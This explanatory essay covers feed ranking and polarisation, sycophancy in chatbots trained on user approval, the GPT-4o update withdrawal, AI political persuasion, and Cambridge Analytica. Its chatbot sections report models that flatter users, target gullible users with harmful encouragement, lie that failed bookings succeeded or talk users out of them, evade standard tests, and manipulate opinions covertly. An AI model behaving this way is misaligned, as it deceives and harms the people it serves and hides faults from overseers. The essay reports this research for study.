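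In all these experiments, the researchers changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users. A participant with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and passed on. If a company changed everybody's feed, people who became less hostile might also share fewer hostile posts, which would affect their friends. On D'Ignazi and colleagues' mock site, one reader's activity changed what the next reader saw. That feedback hardly operates when only a few thousand people on a huge platform have a new ranking.

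Politicians, journalists and influencers would also respond to a platform-wide change. They have little reason to change their style for 9,386 people, but they would have a strong one if anger stopped bringing them an audience across the whole platform. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the benefits of a real launch larger. The researchers also could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so participants received only part of the intended treatment.

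The rankings could also work less well in a full launch. Creators might learn to write posts that are just as divisive but that a language model classifies as constructive, and people who want hostile posts might look for them elsewhere. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed. The team is now building feeds for the social network Bluesky and similar apps, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Those feeds will show how the rankings work outside an experiment, but people who choose them will probably differ from those who don't.

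The experiments also cannot measure the effects of years of use. Effects that are small over weeks may fade or level off instead of adding up to large ones. American polarisation also began rising long before algorithmic feeds existed, so feeds cannot be the only cause. But the results on X suggest that some effects last because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, and an experiment that removes the algorithm after years of use would not detect these effects.

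### Who chooses the direction

This evidence supports some of the criticisms of feeds. A feed can shift opinions on current events within weeks, possibly without anyone intending it, and switching the algorithm off may not reverse the shift. Users are also unlikely to notice, as most of Piccardi and colleagues' participants did not.

The evidence does not show that ranked feeds must make people more hostile. X's algorithm moved opinions to the right without increasing affective polarisation, and several alternative rankings reduced it. The direction of the effect depended on what the ranking favoured, so the harm looks avoidable. Influence itself is harder to remove. Even a chronological feed, which seems neutral, showed Facebook users more political and untrustworthy content and less uncivil content.

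A feed that makes people friendlier to the other party is therefore also steering them. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to rate posts by criteria that researchers had chosen, and two of the five rankings in the later experiment used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped to fund those parts of the study. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the first of these experiments, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led the team to avoid removing any posts. But few people see a post that is moved far enough down the feed. Users who believe the other party is doing serious harm might also object to the goal itself, since they may think their coldness is justified and not want a company to soften it.

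Stray and colleagues recognise this problem and say they want to make political conflict more constructive, not end it. The aim is reasonable, but a company that can reduce hostility by reordering posts could use the same method to favour a party or protect its owner. Such uses would be easier to detect if companies published their ranking criteria and let outsiders test the effects.

Letting users choose their own feed would reduce the company's control, but perhaps not by much. X offered a choice in 2023, but 76% of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

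## Chatbots trained on users' approval

ChatGPT and similar services let users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use these ratings to train a chatbot to produce replies that users like. The chatbot can win approval by giving better answers, by telling users what they want to hear (which researchers call sycophancy), or by influencing users to approve of something they would otherwise have rejected.

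Simulated recommenders acted on the same incentive, mainly when their reward covered a long period. Flattery can raise a chatbot's reward within a single reply, so training it on rewards over a shorter period doesn't remove the incentive.

### How a rating becomes a reward

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text and on examples of good replies. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that this second model scores highly. Thumbs-up ratings can provide an additional score.

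Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a slight preference among raters can grow into a strong habit. A common method gives replies A and B rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B) that fit the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects the mistake. The agreeing reply then gets a reward about 0.41 higher. Training makes high-reward replies more likely but penalises the model for moving far from where it started. In the ideal case, the result is

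new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*βr*),

where *β* measures how hard the training pushes. If the model agreed with 30% of false beliefs before training, it will agree with 39% when *β* is 1 and 76% when *β* is 5. A model that knew its facts well and agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 7%, even with the stronger training.

The effect depends on what raters prefer. If 60% of them had preferred the correction, the stronger training would have cut the model's rate of agreement from 30% to about 5%. But rewards that favoured agreement were common in Shapira and colleagues' experiments.

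They propose subtracting just enough from the reward for replies that agree with the user to stop sycophancy from rising during training. In the example, subtracting 0.41 would keep the rate of sycophancy at 30% but not lower it. The method also requires knowing which beliefs are false, so it is little help when someone asks whether to leave a partner.

### Manipulating the susceptible few

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far a chatbot might go to win approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, most of them played by another copy of Llama, and the researchers then trained it on the users' positive and negative ratings.

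| Setting | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Conversations after they had done it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users did it |
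| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The advice setting is the clearest case of steering, because the model raised its later ratings by changing what users did. It is also the least realistic, since the researchers had programmed users to enjoy the harmful action.

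Not all real users would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in the therapy setting susceptible and had the rest give sensible ratings. The background notes for susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Removing the explicit hints about gullibility did not prevent this.

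Such a model is hard to catch by sampling conversations. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The model trained with that share of susceptible users also scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training.

The first of the researchers' two main remedies was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

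The second remedy used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. A user would eventually discover that a booking had not been made but might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip.

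Asking the model to write out its reasoning did not help either. It nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

These results show what training on approval can produce, but not how often it happens. The users were simulated and the models were small, although larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. Developers also get many of their ratings from paid raters, and the model usually has no information about them, so it can learn to flatter the average rater but not to pick out the gullible ones. Training on users' own ratings removes that protection, because the conversation contains clues about the person who will give the rating.

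### The withdrawal of GPT-4o's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of its users and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

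Giving users' ratings more weight can change which reply scores higher overall. Suppose a candid reply scores 2 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 3 points lower on users' ratings. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and users' ratings have 30%, the candid reply scores 0.5 points higher overall, but with equal weights it scores 0.5 points lower.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs-up reward. The ratings probably contributed to the change, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

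OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose the users' ratings over the experts' impressions and launched the update.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the model. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that measures approval. Choosing a version this way also adds to the pressure from training to win approval, much as selection among recommenders brought back a hidden incentive in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

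OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and to let some volunteers try certain updates first. Its list of changes did not include removing users' ratings from training.

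The withdrawal was quick, but the fault was unusually visible. The model flattered so many users so obviously that they complained. A model that behaved badly with only 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, would have drawn far fewer complaints, and the users it affected might have been the most satisfied.

### Signs of harm in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other institutions. They looked for three kinds of harm to a user's judgment: coming to believe something false, making moral judgments that don't reflect the user's own values, and acting against those values.

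A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. Their analogy is a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. That control creates potential for harm even if the doctor behaves perfectly. Similarly, a conversation in which Claude agrees that the user is the target of a government plot has severe potential for harm, whether or not the user believes it.

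The researchers recorded apparent harm only if the transcript contained signs of it. One sign was a user acting on a false belief, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Another was regret, as when users sent a message Claude had written and later told Claude "it wasn't me".

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

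| Kind of harm | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Actions against the user's values | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |
| Moral judgments that aren't the user's own | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |

The researchers looked for signs of harm in conversations with moderate potential as well as severe potential, so the two columns do not show that most cases of severe potential led to harm. The rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to create false beliefs. The risk was concentrated in certain topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

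False beliefs usually developed through flattery. A user suggested something, Claude emphatically agreed, and the user built on the answer. Claude seldom invented a falsehood itself.

The true rate of harm could be higher or lower than these figures. Researchers who see one conversation at a time miss anyone who later regrets a decision or never realises that a belief is false, so Sharma and colleagues regard their figures as a likely lower bound. But the study had no comparison group, and some users might have reached the same beliefs without Claude. The AI ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a case that a human rated "moderate" and the AI rated "severe" would count as within one level.

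The study also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower when users seemed to have acted or made judgments against their own values, probably because they had noticed and regretted it. These results suggest that training a chatbot only on users' ratings would do little to stop it from confirming delusions, though they don't show that users would have disliked a more careful reply, since they weren't offered one.

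The share of rated conversations that had potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, or whether its users had become more willing to confide in it or to rate such conversations.

### What flattery does to people

Experiments can show what flattery causes, though researchers usually instruct a chatbot to flatter users instead of training it on their approval. The largest effects concern personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested 11 leading models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post selected, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

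They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who got the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. The effects on people's judgment were larger in two other experiments, in which they imagined themselves in a conflict.

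The study compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. It had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. Their three-week experiment divided 1,364 people into four groups. Three of the groups discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. People with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions by the end than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. They were also more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, and by the end were nearly as likely to consult it as to consult friends and family.

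In a separate test, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Many of them said it understood them best.

A third set of results points the other way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people with opposite leanings, those who used the chatbot made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the chatbot to push them further apart.

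This is probably because the chatbot also supplied useful facts and people partly discounted its flattery. When the researchers told it to flatter more, most of this benefit disappeared, though people's choices still did not move significantly further apart than without a chatbot.

The three studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. A flattering chatbot can be better than no advice, especially on a question about money or probability, and still be worse than the same chatbot without the flattery. In a quarrel, there may be fewer facts to offset the flattery, and only the user has told their side.

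Conlon and Schwardmann also found a limit to how much flattery people want. Users rated the extra-flattering version as less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Competition for users may therefore keep some flattery in chatbots without making it grow indefinitely.

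### Measured reductions in sycophancy

Developers have also reduced sycophancy through training. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined conversations in which people sought advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

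Anthropic then trained its next models on relationship guidance data. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and the company reports that the improvement extended to other subjects.

That comparison comes from a stress test. Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic and asked each model to write the next reply. This is a sensible way to check whether a model repeats old mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often the model flatters people in ordinary use. If some of the conversations came from Opus 4.6 itself, the test included cases already known to be hard for that model, which would exaggerate the improvement. An outside group could check the result by running both models on a random sample of new questions.

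### Whether the pressure can be contained

Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that training on approval creates pressure towards flattery only if people approve of flattery more than of candour. On personal matters, they usually do. Participants rated flattering replies higher in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and most preferred the flattering chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' test. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, the pressure is therefore likely to return whenever developers train on users' ratings or use them to decide which version to release.

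How much a chatbot flatters its users still depends on the developer. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They gave it 360 invented conversations designed to lead a chatbot to undermine the user's judgment, and had it choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. Its choices were about as likely to undermine the user's judgment as replies picked at random. Other training signals had apparently offset most of the pressure that raw ratings would have created, but they did not push the chatbot towards safer replies.

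Testing chatbots and withdrawing faulty ones works well for faults that affect many users and that somebody has decided to measure. It gives much less protection to a small group whom the chatbot treats differently. A developer would need to test conversations with vulnerable users separately, using examples from real use, because general tests missed the problem in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Personalisation makes this harder, since a chatbot that remembers its users has more information about which of them will reward flattery.

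Developers could also ask users for a second rating some weeks later, when they know how the advice turned out. This would probably catch many of the messages that people regretted sending. It would help less with someone who still believed in a conspiracy that the chatbot had confirmed, because that person would probably give another thumbs-up. Such cases need a training signal that does not depend on the user's approval, such as a fact-check or a clinician's judgment of the conversation.

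## Cambridge Analytica, AI persuasion and the danger of power not yet used

In *What worries me about AI* (2018), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, warned that a social-media company could gain control over what its users believe and do. The company can measure users' states of mind from what they click, like and write, and it increasingly decides what they read. *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, a summary of the essay, describes how these two abilities form a continuous loop. Software shows a user some posts, observes the reaction and adjusts the next posts until the user's opinions have moved the way the software's owner wants. The owner doesn't need to know why any of the posts work. According to Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018), the AI required is not especially advanced.

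The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind* replied that Chollet had underestimated how hard it is to change people's minds. His argument does depend on this difficulty, because a loop can find the most persuasive post available, but repeating the search will not help much if even that post barely moves anyone. In 2018 neither side had good measurements of what such a loop could achieve, and the most famous example came largely from a company's own marketing.

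### What Cambridge Analytica claimed and what it had

Cambridge Analytica was the main brand of SCL, a British group that sold data analysis and advertising to political campaigns. It boasted in its marketing of "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans".

The data at the centre of the scandal came from a personality quiz. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app that about 300,000 people used. The app could also collect data about their friends, so by Facebook's estimate it reached up to 87 million people. Kogan worked out which Facebook likes correlated with which personality traits, so he could estimate the traits of people who had never taken the quiz. In 2014 his company agreed to sell data to SCL, which eventually received information on about 30 million American voters.

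The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seized SCL's computers and tried to reconstruct what the company had done. Its final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020) lists some of the data that SCL held in September 2015.

| Data | People covered | Data points per person |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | 160 million | About 50 |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | 160 million | About 500 |
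| Consumer data from DataTrust | 100 million | 3,000 |
| Facebook likes | 30 million | 570 |
| Personality profiles | 30 million | 10 |

The ICO thought the marketing claim might be an exaggeration. The ICO's list of data sets is incomplete, but someone in all five would have had about 4,100 data points, and someone in only the first two would have had 550. Much of the information was commercially available, so rival campaigns could have bought it too.

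SCL's methods were also ordinary. Its analysts mostly used free, well-known machine-learning software to predict traits such as which party a voter favoured, and then grouped similar people for advertising. The ICO concluded that the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. Some of SCL's staff doubted that the methods were reliable and worried that the company's public claims did not match its work.

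The company did use the data. The ICO understood that some of it had informed political advertising in the United States, and suspected that this included advertising for the 2016 presidential election, but could not trace particular data to particular campaigns. It found that the company had not worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries. The former MP Ian Lucas (2020), in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, disputed that the letter cleared the company. He described the use of unlawfully obtained data to support Donald Trump as confirmed, a stronger claim than the ICO made. Taking people's data without their permission was wrong whether or not it won any votes.

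Nobody has published an experiment comparing voters who saw Cambridge Analytica's adverts with similar voters who did not, so the adverts' effect, if any, is unknown.

### Matching messages to personalities

The company's idea was that a message works better when it suits the reader's personality. The best-known evidence is a 2017 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues of Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used likes to aim different adverts at, for example, extraverts and introverts. Adverts that matched people's personalities got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than those that did not.

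These percentages apply to very rare events. In a campaign for a beauty retailer, about 3.1 million people saw the adverts and 390 bought something. If matching increased purchases by half, it added roughly one buyer for every 20,000 people who saw a matching advert.

Dean Eckles and colleagues argued in 2018 that even these gains were uncertain. Facebook's software shows each advert to the people it predicts will respond, so those who saw matching adverts may already have differed from those who saw mismatched ones. Selling someone make-up is also easier than changing their vote.

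Studies disagree about whether tailoring AI-written messages to their recipients makes them more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which found that messages tailored to psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, with political experiments that found only small gains. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages on controversial issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The studies define tailoring differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

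### How far a conversation moves political opinions

Cambridge Analytica could choose which advert a voter saw, but a chatbot can also answer the voter's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, used three experiments with 76,977 British adults to measure how much talking to a chatbot changes political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group, and were 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

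The researchers personalised some models by giving them participants' initial opinions and reasons, and others by training them on data that included age, gender and party. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped more, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, whereas training a model with ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points.

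One of the methods resembled Chollet's loop. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial ones only about 0.6. It also made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. The loop therefore works, although it fell far short of controlling people's beliefs. A company with millions of users could run many more rounds of it.

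More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Models persuaded people best when they made many checkable claims, and 81% of these claims were accurate overall. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

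The persuasion does not seem to depend on the false claims. A model instructed to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims, in which case an honest chatbot could be nearly as persuasive.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during real elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in an experiment with more than 2,300 participants, two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the effect of ordinary adverts in the 2016 and 2020 elections. If Cambridge Analytica's adverts worked about as well as others, they moved the people who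 saw them by around one point.

A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

Facts also mattered in Canada, where a chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when it could not. In Poland, removing personalisation did not significantly change the effect on how people intended to vote, although it weakened one candidate's gain in turnout among his own supporters.

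### How long the effects last, and whether people act

In Hackenburg and Tappin's experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained more than a month later. They compared each person's change at the follow-up with that person's change right after the conversation. Comparing the two groups directly gave a similar share, 26%, but the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

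A study with a longer follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that much less of the effect lasted. It compared AI with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, yet AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. When AI had to write as slowly and briefly as people do, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. To influence an election, a campaign would need to reach people shortly before they voted or talk to them repeatedly.

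A brief effect may still be enough when the goal is an immediate action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing also came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Studies that measure only opinions could therefore miss much of AI's power to mobilise supporters, although signing a petition takes less effort than most political action.

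### Attempts to manipulate and their success

Persuading someone with evidence differs from frightening or shaming them. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call influence manipulative when it bypasses a person's ability to reason. In a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they separately measured how often Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate participants and how often participants changed their minds.

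Participants made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, some talked to a model with a hidden goal but no such instructions, and a third group read cards that favoured one side. On public policy, 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the model without those instructions.

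Despite this difference, the first model was usually no more successful than the second. It did better on one measure for investments and one for health, but on none for public policy. People's beliefs tended to change less when a model appealed to fear and guilt. This may mean that such appeals backfire, or that the model used them when someone was already resisting. Both models generally changed more minds than the cards did on policy and investments, so a system that seldom manipulates people can still influence them.

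This limits what developers can learn from tests that only count attempts. In *CogManip* (2026), an AI judge scored 13 models for 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios. Four of the five most capable models on a general ranking had the four worst scores, which suggests the risk may grow with ability. But the exception, GPT-5.4, ranked second, so a capable model isn't necessarily manipulative. The scores don't show whether any of the models would have changed a real person's mind.

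### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Participants in these experiments were paid to have a conversation that someone else had planned. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied whether a chatbot could influence people who were using it for their own purposes. They built an AI assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

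Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely distinguishable from zero. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

Velez and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of opportunity. Only 60% of people in the covert group ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But this cannot be the whole explanation. Even if the covert arguments affected only those 60%, the average effect on them was 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant could also mention basic income only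 in passing, which is much weaker than a sustained argument.

A side experiment is more worrying. The researchers told the assistant to present social media favourably to some people and even-handedly to others, and paid everyone to discuss the subject with it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A chatbot's owner could therefore probably influence people more by slanting answers to questions they already ask than by slipping in subjects they have not raised.

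Velez and colleagues conclude that to have much effect, a company would have to persuade people openly, which regulators and customers could more easily notice. This is reassuring about covert remarks on a subject few people raise, but less so about slanted answers, because nobody in the experiment received one to a question they had thought of themselves.

### Power that nobody has used

Some philosophers argue that power can make people unfree before anyone uses it. On the republican view of freedom, which Philip Pettit set out in *Republicanism* (1997), people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their choices. A standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. Pettit considers the slave unfree because everything the slave does depends on the master's continued goodwill, a condition he calls domination. The slave would count as free if freedom meant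 being left alone.

A similar argument applies to feeds and chatbots, whose owners can change what millions of people read and so influence some of their choices. Owners can do this whenever they like, without users' agreement and often without their noticing. The users are therefore dominated, even if the owner has never tried to change anyone's mind. An experiment that finds the present feed has little effect does not refute this.

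Measurements still matter, because the danger depends on the owner really having the power. A master can do almost anything to a slave, whereas a company whose best efforts barely change people's opinions has little power to abuse. Users can also leave, although this is hard if their friends or work are on the platform. The experiments suggest that chatbot owners' power is real but limited, and greatest when people are willing to discuss the subject at length. Hackenburg and Wagner's team add that equal access to AI would not remove this power. Even if both sides in an election used the same models, the developer could favour one side by deciding which positions the models would argue for.

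In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), Claire Benn and Seth Lazar consider how society as a whole is affected by AI that uses people's data to target them and try to shape their behaviour. Critics often complain that a company has invaded a particular user's privacy, or exploited or manipulated that user. Benn and Lazar argue that each of these complaints is stronger when it concerns the social structure such systems create, including who gains power over whom. They conclude that the central problem is a crisis of legitimacy.

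Looking at one user at a time can miss the problem. Suppose a chatbot's owner could change the votes of 1% of ten million users. If it did, 99% of users would be right to say that the chatbot had not changed their vote, and the rest could not prove that it had. But 100,000 votes would have changed, which is enough to decide many elections. The owner would have this power even if it had not yet wronged anyone, and no voter would have agreed to it.

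### Newspapers, checks and sales talk

One reply is that every capable institution holds such power. Newspapers, banks and armies could all do great harm if they chose to, and The Verge pointed out that other technology companies had much the same power as Facebook. Pettit could accept this, since he objects to all unchecked power. But then his argument gives no special reason to object to systems that predict and steer people.

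Such a reason has to come from how these systems differ from other institutions. Anyone can buy a newspaper and see its slant, so rivals can criticise it. Feeds and chats are private, so outsiders can't see a pattern across millions of users unless the company shares data or they run their own tests. This difference supports stricter scrutiny of feeds and chatbots but doesn't show that they are wrong in themselves.

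Checks may also end the domination without removing the system. For Pettit, a government that taxes people interferes with them but does not dominate them if they control it through fair elections, courts and laws. Similarly, a law could require a company to publish its chatbot's standing instructions and let outsiders test the answers for slant, and it could give a regulator the power to stop abuses. The company would still influence people, but not however it pleased. A promise to behave well would not be enough, because the company could withdraw it. If such checks can work, whether a system dominates people depends on the laws around it.

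The checks must work in time, however. The ICO sent its final letter almost four years after the 2016 election, and by then SCL had stopped trading. Checks run by a government also don't protect people when that government is the threat, as in Xinjiang.

A third reply is that warnings about irresistible technology help the people who sell it. The historian Lee Vinsel calls criticism that repeats a company's own exaggerations "criti-hype". For example, anyone who cited Cambridge Analytica's 5,000 data points as a warning was also repeating its advert. The reply works less well against recent research on chatbots, much of which comes from universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. These institutions do not sell persuasion, and they have published small effects as well as large ones.

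Exaggeration also weakens the argument about domination, because a company does not dominate people through powers it only pretends to have. But it may still hold their data, which a more capable organisation could acquire.

### When data and models change hands

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of the republican view, argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power that nobody is likely to use hardly reduces freedom. Even on their view, unused power can matter over long periods, because owners and their plans change. If a system had a 3% chance each year of passing to someone who would abuse it, the chance of that happening within 20 years would be about 46%.

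Kogan's app is an example of such a change of purpose. People took a personality quiz, and a political consultancy ended up with profiles of them and their friends. In 2014, Facebook refused Kogan's request for longer access to its data but let the app keep running for a grace period. He kept collecting data for commercial purposes during that period. The ICO later found data in personal Gmail accounts, and evidence that Kogan or his company had shared some with the University of Toronto and another firm.

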